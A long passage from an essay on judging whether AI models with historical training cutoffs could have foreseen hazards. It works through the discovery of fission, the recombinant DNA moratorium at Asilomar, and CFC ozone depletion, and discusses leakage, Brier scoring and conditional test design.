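*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) surveys four decades of public statements about atomic energy. People imagined atomic weapons almost as soon as they knew about radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century, and asked whether they would use it to destroy themselves.

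A model with a 1930 cutoff could therefore mention "atomic bombs" without leakage. A tester checking its answers for later vocabulary should search instead for "fission", which the physicist Otto Frisch borrowed from biology in January 1939.

None of these writers knew how a bomb could work. Wells's bombs depend on speeding up radioactive decay, and Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, pointed out in 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed. Soddy had identified the main obstacle by 1904, which was that the break-up of one radioactive atom doesn't cause another to break up, whereas each molecule in a chemical explosive sets off its neighbours. A tester who graded outcome and mechanism separately would pass Wells only on the outcome.

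Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) says there was "absolutely no way to foresee" a weapon of mass destruction from the discovery of radioactivity, the nucleus or even the neutron. That seems right about the route to the weapon but too strong about the weapon itself, which several people had described in print.

Some physicists also argued that it would never happen. Rutherford told a friend in 1922 that if atoms could be made to disintegrate dangerously, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Robert Millikan argued in 1928 that the elements able to release energy by breaking up made up less than 1% of all matter, though Badash and colleagues observe that 1% of the earth's crust is still a great deal of material.

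### The neutron and the chain reaction

In 1932 James Chadwick identified the neutron, which has no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. That year John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. At 1 MeV per proton, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

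Rutherford had this inefficiency in mind in September 1933, when he dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Reports of his prediction differ. Badash and colleagues quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge, which was correct. In a 1939 biography, he is reported as thinking "we are not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, which turned out to be wrong. Around 1930 he had also told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. A tester comparing a model with the experts of 1933 therefore can't simply take Rutherford's forecast from a newspaper.

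The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. As Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences*, it occurred to him while crossing a street that an element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. A large enough mass of it could then sustain a chain reaction, the step that Soddy had found missing. If the number of splitting nuclei doubled at each stage, one would become about 10²⁴ after eighty stages, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

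Szilard's first candidate for a nuclear chain reaction was beryllium, which can't sustain one. It looked promising because the published mass of helium was wrong. A forecaster with access to all the literature of 1933 would have had the same wrong figure, and might have relied on it to warn, correctly, that a chain reaction was possible.

Szilard wasn't quite alone in foreseeing a nuclear chain reaction. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said in conversation that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". In his Nobel lecture the following year, Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear transformations that would spread in chain reactions. A model with a 1936 cutoff could therefore have learned the general idea from published work, though without Szilard's condition about neutrons.

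Other leading physicists were becoming more pessimistic. Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Rutherford was more precise that month and thought slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. A forecaster who followed expert opinion might well have given a lower probability in 1936 than in 1932. So a dip in a model's forecast probability shortly before the discovery is not a sign that something is wrong with the model.

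### Could physicists have found fission by 1935?

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made heavier elements, but they had actually split the uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi hadn't ruled out other explanations, and almost everyone ignored her. In the translation that Ptak (2012) quotes, she wrote that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments".

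In *On the belated discovery of fission*, Pearson (2015) argues that physicists missed several chances to find fission years earlier. Two of Fermi's collaborators, Emilio Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, later suggested that fission could have been discovered by 1935. The experiment Frisch used to confirm fission in January 1939 would have been no harder in 1935. Fermi did a version of it, but he had wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block unwanted particles, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses that fission produces and blamed their electronics. In 1936 the chemist Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, but his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the result away.

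Physicists also had most of the theory they needed to foresee the consequences of fission. By 1933 Werner Heisenberg had established, at least qualitatively, that heavy nuclei are less tightly bound than medium-sized ones, so splitting one should release energy. Counting the neutrons suggests that it should release some of them as well. A uranium-238 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 147 neutrons. If it splits into barium (56 protons) and krypton (36), it has 15 more neutrons than the heaviest stable forms of those elements can hold (82 and 50). Most of the surplus turns into protons through radioactive decay, but physicists could expect some neutrons to escape.

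Pearson concedes that hindsight makes it easy to argue that most discoveries could have come sooner, and a four-year delay isn't unusual. The missed chances are also poor evidence of what a reader could have predicted, because the foil, the odd pulses and Strassmann's barium were in laboratories, not in journals. Of the events on Pearson's list, a forecaster using only published work would have known about Fermi's results, Noddack's objection and the binding energies.

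That forecaster would also have had a strong argument against expecting fission. According to George Gamow's theory of radioactive decay, uranium hit by a slow neutron was about 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split in half as to emit an alpha particle, a small cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The calculation assumed that the neutron interacts with only one part of the nucleus. Bohr proposed in 1936 that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus, but his proposal didn't explain how the nucleus could split. Meitner and Frisch explained this at the end of 1938 by picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid that wobbles until it breaks.

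A sensible forecaster in 1935 still wouldn't have given fission a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵³, because the theory might not apply. If they thought there was a 10% chance that it failed for heavy nuclei, and a 20% chance of fission in that case, their estimate would be 2%, nearly all of it from the chance that the theory was wrong.

A forecast of 2% may not be too low, even though fission was already happening in Rome. Research groups in Rome, Paris and Berlin worked on uranium over those four years and missed it, with far more evidence than a reader of journals had. Their failures weren't independent, because all three groups assumed that nothing larger than an alpha particle could come out of the nucleus. But a model trained on their papers would probably have learned the same assumption. If a model put fission at 90% in 1935, I would suspect leakage of later knowledge before exceptional foresight.

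A 2% estimate could have been useful if it had come with a suggestion to repeat the pulse experiment without the foil. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements for signs of a chain reaction and thought £2,000 would be enough, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann couldn't raise the money. It's unclear whether success would have been good for the world. Pearson thinks that if physicists had discovered fission even two years earlier, nuclear weapons might have been used sooner in the Second World War, though fear of them could conceivably have prevented the war.

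### Five weeks in early 1939

Hahn and Strassmann (1939) reported in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, published on January 6, that irradiated uranium contained barium. They were reluctant to believe the result because it contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics. By then, Meitner and Frisch had worked out that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in even the most energetic chemical reactions.

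Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people, Szilard and Landau, who thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission. After the news, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. The count of two may be low, because John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since 1932–35. Even so, the idea was clearly much easier to think of once people knew that uranium could split.

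Even then, some excellent physicists missed the possibility of a chain reaction. Badash and colleagues report that it didn't occur to Frisch or Meitner. When a colleague suggested it to Frisch, he reasoned that uranium deposits couldn't still exist if a chain reaction were possible. This repeats Rutherford's argument about the ancient planet, and it applies only to uranium as it occurs in nature. At the California Institute of Technology, physicists who heard the news treated fission as a purely scientific problem. Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, then saw the pulses, suggested within minutes that neutrons should come out, and was soon talking about bombs.

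Badash and colleagues date the first printed link between fission and explosives to February 11, in a magazine article that told readers to discount talk of the world being "blown to bits". From then on, a model could repeat a published suggestion, so a tester who wants the model to make the connection itself has a 36-day window between the barium paper and that article.

The evidence changed quickly after that. On March 18 Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, and on April 22 they estimated 3.5 neutrons per fission (the correct figure is about 2.5). By the end of April, officials in Germany and Britain were trying to secure uranium. A test set in "early 1939" could therefore be any of several different tests, and models with yearly cutoffs can't separate them. The tester could instead take a model whose training text ends in 1938 and give it the papers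 from January, then March, then April.

### Fermi's ten percent

When Szilard heard about fission, he wanted physicists to keep any work on neutron emission secret. He asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, to speak to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

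The chain reaction turned out to be possible, so Fermi's 10% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.81. If it had been impossible, the penalty would have been 0.01. Neither penalty shows whether the estimate was reasonable. Suppose Fermi had given 10% to ten similar possibilities and one had come true. His average penalty would be 0.09 and he would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looked only at the one that came true would still see 0.81.

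Szilard concluded immediately that the fragments must emit neutrons, for the reason shown in the arithmetic above, so a low probability for emission would be hard to defend. But a chain reaction also needs enough neutrons to make up for those that escape or get absorbed. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower number could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. If he had put emission at 80% and enough neutrons at one in eight, the product would be 10%. One in eight still looks low to me, since one arrangement of uranium could fail and another succeed, but it isn't absurd.

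We also don't know how exact the 10% was, because Szilard told the story from memory around 1960, after Fermi's death. Retellings can also lose the date, which matters because 10% would have been a bold forecast before anyone knew about fission but was a cautious one afterwards. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, for example, moves from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's answer without mentioning the five years in between.

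Fermi and Szilard may have disagreed mostly about what to do. Szilard recalls that both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. A 10% chance would have justified delaying a few papers under either of the thresholds used earlier, 0.2% and 2%. Although Fermi rejected secrecy, he started measuring the neutrons, and in March he briefed the US Navy.

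### What the journals left out

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty, because only the government could keep a patent secret. The patent became public in 1949. If the builders of a vintage model filter patents by filing date, a corpus that ends in 1935 will wrongly include this one.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how physicists tried to withhold their papers. In March 1939 the Columbia groups sent their results on neutrons to the *Physical Review* and asked it to delay printing them. Szilard and his friends won promises of support from physicists in Britain and the United States, and Bohr reluctantly agreed. Joliot-Curie's team refused. Their telegram mentioned an American press release from February that seemed to have already revealed the secret, though it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron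 emission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. The Columbia papers came out in April, so the delay was only about a month.

The second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of secrecy, but then withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for building a reactor. Louis Turner, at Princeton, withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new element that could also undergo fission. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks the sensitive ones stopped appearing.

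In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Others had assumed it would take tons, which had been one of the best reasons to think that nobody could build a bomb during the war. Frisch and Peierls put the calculation, their most important result, in a secret memorandum to the British government and never tried to publish it.

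In May 1940, *Scientific American* published an article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". It described a French experiment in which the chain reaction died out, and reported that most scientists thought chain reactions would probably die out in general. *Don't Worry*, a recent blog post about the article, points out that the experiment was sound but that engineers could change its conditions. Frisch had also overlooked this when he reasoned about uranium deposits.

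The physicists withheld these papers because the results made a bomb look more feasible. The published record of 1940 was therefore more reassuring than the full evidence, especially on the most dangerous topics. A model restricted to that record might give a bomb a lower probability at the end of 1940 than a year earlier, while people with access to the secret work were becoming more worried. The lower forecast would then be a correct inference from incomplete evidence.

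A very good reader might have noticed that prominent physicists and chemists had stopped publishing. According to Ord, this is how Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb. To give a model the same chance, the tester would have to tell it who had published on what in each month. The inference isn't as safe as it looks now, because some physicists had moved to other war work.

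### A fair probability at each date

The table splits each forecast into a question about discovery (will anyone find a way to release nuclear energy in bulk within thirty years?) and a question about danger. The percentages are my rough judgments for a forecaster who has read everything in print, and hindsight has surely affected them. In the first three rows, I could accept totals three times as high or one third as high.

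| Cutoff | What a well-read forecaster could infer | What was missing | Discovery × danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1930 | Atoms hold vast energy, and armies would want it | Any way for one nucleus to set off another | 5% × 30% | 1.5% |
| End of 1933 | Neutrons can enter nuclei easily | A reaction that releases more neutrons than it uses | 8% × 30% | 2.4% |
| End of 1935 | Uranium behaves strangely under neutrons and might be breaking up | Proof that it splits, and a theory that allows it | 10% × 30% | 3% |
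| February 10, 1939 | Uranium splits, releases 200 MeV and probably emits neutrons | The number of neutrons | 40% × 40% | 16% |
| End of 1940 | A chain reaction is likely, and the great powers are at war | The small amount of uranium-235 needed | 75% × 40% | 30% |

Every total is above the earlier 0.2% threshold, but the kind of precaution that threshold assumed wasn't available in 1930. The bishop of Ripon had suggested in 1927, not entirely seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. A forecaster could hardly have proposed anything narrower without knowing which experiments mattered, and a 1.5% chance of a bomb wouldn't have persuaded many people to give up a decade of science. By February 1939, the precaution could be as narrow as delaying papers on one measurement. For this hazard, the date when a model can identify what to be careful about is more informative than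 the date when its probability passes a threshold.

### Asking "what if" instead

The case is a poor test of whether a model can predict fission itself. A good forecaster would have given fission a low probability, and the best clues were never published. A confident prediction would mostly suggest that the model had seen information from after the discovery.

It is a much better test of conditional reasoning. Szilard and Landau showed that someone in 1933 or 1934 could work out what would follow if an element released more neutrons than it absorbed. A tester could put that premise to a model with a 1933 cutoff and ask about the consequences. The full premise gives away a lot, so the tester could borrow Evans's idea of hints and supply it in stages:

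1. A neutron can split a heavy nucleus into two large pieces.
2. The split also releases neutrons.
3. It releases more than one neutron on average.

The model's forecasts can be compared with those of physicists at the time. Oppenheimer needed only the first hint to foresee a weapon, while Frisch had the same hint and didn't think of a chain reaction. The controls would be imaginary discoveries that sound as dramatic as fission but have no dangerous applications, such as a heavy nucleus that absorbs a neutron and emits only an electron. If a model predicts a superweapon from these too, its forecasts don't reflect an understanding of the physics.

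The tester would need a separate second question about governments. In April 1939 Bohr argued that a bomb was impractical because making one "would take the entire efforts of a country". The project was enormous, but Ord puts its peak cost, in 1944, at about 0.4% of US economic output. The tester could tell the model that a bomb is possible but would require one of the largest industrial projects in history, and ask whether any government would pay for it. The answer depends on how states behave in wartime, and a model trained on the newspapers of 1914–18 would have plenty of evidence about that.

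## Recombinant DNA and CFCs: what could be foreseen, and when

Hiroshima left no doubt that fission research had led to a weapon. Recombinant DNA research has had no comparable event, and forty years after biologists first warned about it, scientists still disagreed about whether the warnings had been reasonable. This makes it hard to say what the right forecast was. CFCs did cause serious harm, but only decades after chemists introduced them, and in a part of the atmosphere that nobody associated with refrigerators, so it is hard to say when a forecaster should have started looking for the harm.

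### Biologists warn about their own experiments

People sometimes cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success for scientists who spotted a danger early and dealt with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether that story is true and published a case study by one of its researchers (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) follows the episode from the first private worries to the present.

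In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to bacterial DNA. The next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and objected. Berg's group joined the DNA in 1972, but Berg talked to colleagues about the hazards and decided not to put it into bacteria.

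At a conference in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for combining DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the academy and published the letter in *Science* that September. The academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards.

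Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and to rule out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to get its funding. It began loosening them in 1978, and Grace reports that by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research.

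Boyer's method first appeared in a journal in November 1973, two months after the Singer–Söll letter, so a model given the method has probably been given the warning too. To test whether a model could raise the alarm itself, the tester would have to limit it to texts published before a cutoff in the eleven months between October 1972, when Berg's group published its work on joining DNA, and September 1973. Those texts would include evidence that biologists could join DNA, but not the method that was about to make it easier.

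Time's *Doomsday* compared the moratorium with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. But that secrecy made the journals of 1940 too reassuring, whereas the biologists stopped their experiments and published their worries. A model with a 1975 cutoff would therefore find many expert warnings about recombinant DNA and almost no data, and it could give a high probability of harm just by repeating the warnings.

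### The harms they feared

Berg and colleagues described how the joined DNA could spread by accident. Biologists need a bacterium such as *E. coli* to copy it. Some strains of *E. coli* live in people's intestines and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The joined DNA could therefore pass from a laboratory culture to a researcher's gut, and from there to other bacteria and other people.

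They wanted to defer two types of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy, which might have spread cancer through the population. They also urged caution with ordinary animal DNA, because much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. Other scientists worried about gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, new plant diseases, and bacteria that might provoke the immune system.

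The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and its members didn't necessarily think that harm was more likely than not. A seven-month pause could be worthwhile even if the chance of a new contagious cancer was a few percent or less.

Some reasons to doubt these fears were already known. Biologists had worked with mutant bacteria for years and found them unusually weak. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that bacteria carrying foreign genes would compete poorly outside the laboratory. Grace notes that judging the risk took expertise in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, which most of the molecular biologists probably lacked. A model trained on the literature of all these fields might have estimated a lower risk than Berg's committee did.

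Biologists later found that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the combinations made in laboratories were less novel than they had seemed. In 1979 researchers at the NIH reported that mice did not become infected when fed or injected with live *E. coli* carrying the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. This was the second type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked biologists to defer, so the precaution had delayed some of the best evidence about whether it was necessary. A forecaster limited to the literature of 1973 could not have known the result.

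### Three explanations for a disaster that didn't happen

No large-scale harm followed. This may be because the danger was imaginary, because the precautions prevented real harm, or because the research carried a small chance of a disaster that happened not to occur.

Suppose a model with an early 1973 cutoff gives a 0.3 probability that recombinant DNA research will cause large-scale harm within thirty years. If the question is whether harm occurred, the answer is no, and the Brier penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 under all three explanations. But a forecaster can score better on that question because of other people's precautions. A fairer question is whether harm would have occurred without those precautions, and the penalty then depends on which explanation is true. The table also includes a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.01.

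| Explanation | Harm without precautions? | Penalty for 0.3 | Penalty for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Real hazard, averted | Yes | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Small chance that didn't come up | No | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

If the precautions averted a disaster, the 0.3 forecast was too low and the relaxed forecaster did very badly. Under the other two explanations, the relaxed forecaster did best by a wide margin.

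The score also can't distinguish a false alarm from a lucky escape. In this one case, a forecast of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.09 whatever the true chance of harm was. If that chance was 5%, the forecast overestimated the danger, and over many such hazards it would average a penalty of 0.11, against 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05. If the chance was 30%, the forecast was exactly right, and its average penalty of 0.21 would be the lowest possible.

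Grace accepts that people can sensibly prepare for a danger they think unlikely, but judges the scientists' predictions worse than those of people who thought the risk even smaller. The scientists did score worse on this one outcome, but that is little evidence of poor judgment, just as the penalty of 0.81 is little evidence that Fermi's estimate of ten percent was poor.

Events after 1978 do help to choose between the explanations. As the NIH relaxed its rules, precautions became a weaker explanation for the absence of harm. Biologists also found that the *E. coli* strains they had disabled to prevent survival outside the laboratory were hardier than they had believed, so the early precautions had been less effective than intended. If lightly regulated research had carried a 10% chance of disaster each year, the chance of thirty years without one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 1% a year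 it would be 74%, and at 0.1% a year it would be 97%. The decades without a disaster are therefore strong evidence against a large hazard, but they barely distinguish a small hazard from none. Even this comparison makes the research look slightly safer than it was, because Asilomar made laboratories lastingly more careful in general.

Grace concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent", which fits this record. Grace finds no strong evidence that disaster was near, but also no strong argument for safety that scientists should have seen in advance. Most of the relevant scientists thought the concern was worth acting on, so Grace tentatively supposes it was. But their votes are an imperfect guide to what they thought of the danger, because some wanted to act before the government imposed its own rules and others wanted to get back to their experiments. James Watson signed the 1974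 letter but soon changed his mind, and at Asilomar he, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' recommendations.

A tester could try to express this uncertainty in the case label. If the tester thinks there was a 5% chance that the research would have caused harm without precautions, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.11 for the 0.3 forecast and about 0.049 for the 0.01 forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 0.05, the tester's own estimate. The score therefore measures how closely the model agrees with the tester, and a more accurate forecast would get a worse score.

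Questions about facts that the precautions couldn't change would be more informative. Will mice become infected if they eat *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a tumour virus? Will a laboratory strain establish itself in the human gut? Do unrelated organisms exchange DNA in nature? Biologists later answered each question by experiment, and each concerns a step in the chain of events that Berg and colleagues feared. Evaluators could score a model's answers without deciding what would have happened without Asilomar.

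The tester also has to decide which harms count. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace decades later that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, so including weapons might not change the label. Extending the deadline from thirty years to fifty might change it, because the longer period would include the COVID-19 pandemic, and whether that began in a laboratory is still disputed.

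### A gas that nothing seemed to destroy

CFCs have a clearer label. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer and chemist, announced a new refrigerant to replace gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. He demonstrated its safety by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. After the Second World War, manufacturers also put CFCs in spray cans. By 1972 the world was producing about 800,000 tons a year of the two main kinds, and US production of fluorocarbons had been growing by 8.7% a year.

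The British scientist James Lovelock had invented an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases. On a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971, he found CFC-11 in every air sample. The atmosphere held about as much of the gas as industry had ever made. He published the results in *Nature* in 1973 and wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* calls this remark completely wrong, though Lovelock was right that one part in ten billion would not poison anyone. In *Chlorine* (1996), the chemist George Porter explains that the gases seemed harmless because they were so inert.

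If someone built a vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1973, its training data would include the leading expert's assurance that CFCs were safe. Checking whether its forecast contradicts him would be a good test of whether the model reasons from evidence or repeats authorities.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland*. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls wondering whether chemists knew enough to predict what would eventually happen to such a molecule. Mario Molina joined his group in 1973 and chose the problem from several on offer, although neither man had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

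Molina and Rowland began with how the lower atmosphere removes gases. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, but CFCs are transparent to the light that reaches the ground. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs hardly dissolve. Reactive fragments of water molecules attack most compounds with carbon–hydrogen bonds, but these CFCs have none. The molecules would therefore drift for decades, until some rose above most of the ozone, to about 25 or 30 kilometres. There, ultraviolet light of short enough wavelength would break them apart and release chlorine atoms.

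Molina and Rowland then asked what the chlorine would do. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the product gives it up when it meets a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the cycle and can repeat it. Rowland puts the total at about 100,000 ozone molecules destroyed for each chlorine atom. If each atom had destroyed only one, there would have been little to worry about. All the chlorine in a year's production of CFCs at the 1972 rate would have removed less than one ozone molecule in 4,000, and sunlight constantly makes new ozone.

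Their paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. The research began with the question "What will eventually happen to this compound?" and led to a warning about the whole planet. That question is unusually good for a backtest because it contains no hint of harm.

### The facts they joined

*History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, by the NASA scientist Richard Stolarski, traces the chlorine chemistry back to 1907, when Fritz Weigert discovered that ozone breaks down much faster under blue light if chlorine is present. Weigert wrote in German, but Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville published a study of the same effect in English in 1934.

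| Fact | Available from | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine speeds the breakdown of ozone in light | 1907 | Weigert, in the laboratory |
| Most ozone is high in the atmosphere | 1918 | Robert Strutt, by shining ultraviolet light across a valley |
| CFCs are very unreactive | About 1930 | The chemists who developed them |
| Sunlight makes ozone at high altitude, where there are also free oxygen atoms | 1930 | Sydney Chapman, in theory |
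| ClO exists and forms from chlorine atoms | 1950 | Porter, using brief flashes of light |
| Traces of a catalyst can limit the amount of ozone, and a long-lived gas can carry it up | 1970–71 | Paul Crutzen, for nitrogen oxides |
| CFCs have built up throughout the lower atmosphere | 1971–73 | Lovelock |
| Ultraviolet light found only at high altitude can break CFCs apart | By 1973 | Laboratory chemists, with further measurements by Molina and Rowland |
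| Chlorine reacts with ozone far more often than with methane, which would interrupt the cycle | 1973 | Laboratory chemists, with calculations by Molina and Rowland |

Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had most of the list before Molina and Rowland did. They studied chlorine because the planned space shuttle's boosters would release hydrogen chloride in the upper atmosphere. When they mentioned the idea to the chemist Don Stedman in 1972, he replied, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" They worked out the destructive cycle in 1973. Another colleague asked why they bothered, since the shuttle would release so little. Stolarski answered that somebody might find a larger source. Lovelock had already found such a source but had not connected it with ozone.

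Porter had studied ClO since about 1950. He recalls that nobody knew of any chlorine in the upper atmosphere, so chemists who studied ClO saw no reason to connect it with ozone.

### Could a model have joined them earlier?

A model given only texts published by the end of 1930 could have found reports that chlorine destroys ozone, that most ozone is high in the atmosphere, and that a new gas containing chlorine was remarkably hard to break down. None of those facts required a new concept. But the model would also have had to predict that manufacturers would put a refrigerant into billions of spray cans, and that the gas would rise intact past everything that might remove it. The danger depended at least as much on the scale of use as on the chemistry.

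A model in 1955 would have been in a better position. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a 60% chance that production will grow to hundreds of thousands of tons a year, a 30% chance that most of the gas will reach the upper atmosphere if so, a 50% chance that sunlight will then free the chlorine, and a 10% chance that the chlorine will destroy enough ozone to matter. Multiplying these gives 0.9%, which is above the 0.2% threshold used earlier. That would have been a good reason for a funder to pay for a cheap experiment to see whether ultraviolet light breaks a CFC apart, but not for governments to ban spray cans.

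Two gaps in the evidence would have kept the model from predicting much more. Before Lovelock's measurements, nobody could rule out that an unknown process in soil, seawater or living things removed CFCs near the ground. A reader could infer that CFCs would accumulate because they are inert, but not with much confidence. Until the early 1970s, chemists also lacked good measurements of how fast the chlorine reactions go at upper-atmosphere temperatures. Without those rates, a model could predict that chlorine would destroy some ozone, but not whether the loss would be 10% or 0.01%.

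A serious warning, rather than a suggestion for an experiment, was therefore probably possible no earlier than 1971 or 1972. By then Lovelock's first results were out, and Crutzen had shown how nitrous oxide, a gas that survives long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, carries nitrogen up to the ozone. A model could have been used to search by analogy for gases that might carry chlorine there. That would have brought the warning forward by two or three years, which is useful, but still long after CFCs were invented.

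Even this may be too generous, because some very good scientists studied atmospheric chlorine in 1973 and concluded that it plays no major role in destroying ozone in the normal atmosphere. In *HOx, NOx, and ClOx*, submitted that November, Wofsy and McElroy (1974) estimated that sea salt puts about 200 million tons of gaseous chlorine into the air each year, industry about 10 million, mostly as hydrogen chloride, and volcanoes about 9 million.

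A forecaster who ranked these sources of chlorine by the weight released each year would have put CFCs, the dangerous one, last, at 800,000 tons. The danger depends on how long a gas stays in the air. Wofsy and McElroy estimated that hydrogen chloride stays there for about nine and a half days. At 220 million tons a year, the figure they used for that estimate, the air holds about 6 million tons at any time, mostly near the ground. If CFCs last fifty years, releasing 800,000 tons a year would eventually build up a stock of 40 million tons, which can leave the air only through the ozone layer.

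Porter concludes from this history that humans cannot foresee the consequences of their actions, that the industrial chemists did all the testing anyone could reasonably expect, and that safety depends on scientists being free to follow their curiosity. His own career supports the last point, since nobody would have funded work on ClO in 1950 to protect the ozone layer. But he also credits Lovelock, Rowland and others with ideas that nobody had said or thought before, and Stedman's remark suggests that this is partly wrong. People in different fields had already thought of most of the pieces, but nobody connected them until a chemist happened to attend the right workshop. An AI that reads every field could reduce that dependence on luck, though it couldn't have supplied Lovelock's measurements.

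A modern model would recognise CFCs, but a tester could check its reasoning by changing the molecule. If all the chlorine were replaced with fluorine, the danger to ozone should nearly vanish, because fluorine atoms quickly react with methane and drop out of the cycle. If the molecule instead contained a few hydrogen atoms, much of the gas should break down before it reaches the ozone layer. A model that predicts the same damage from all three gases is relying on a learned association between refrigerants and ozone rather than on the chemistry.

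### The ozone hole surprised the people who had warned

Molina and Rowland's forecast did well at first. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the upper atmosphere, and the amounts of CFC-11 at each height closely matched the calculations. Physics Today reported that year that the groups modelling ozone loss agreed to within a factor of about two. Rowland and Molina calculated that CFCs had already reduced ozone by around 1%, and that the loss would grow to 15 or 20% if industry kept releasing them at the same rate.

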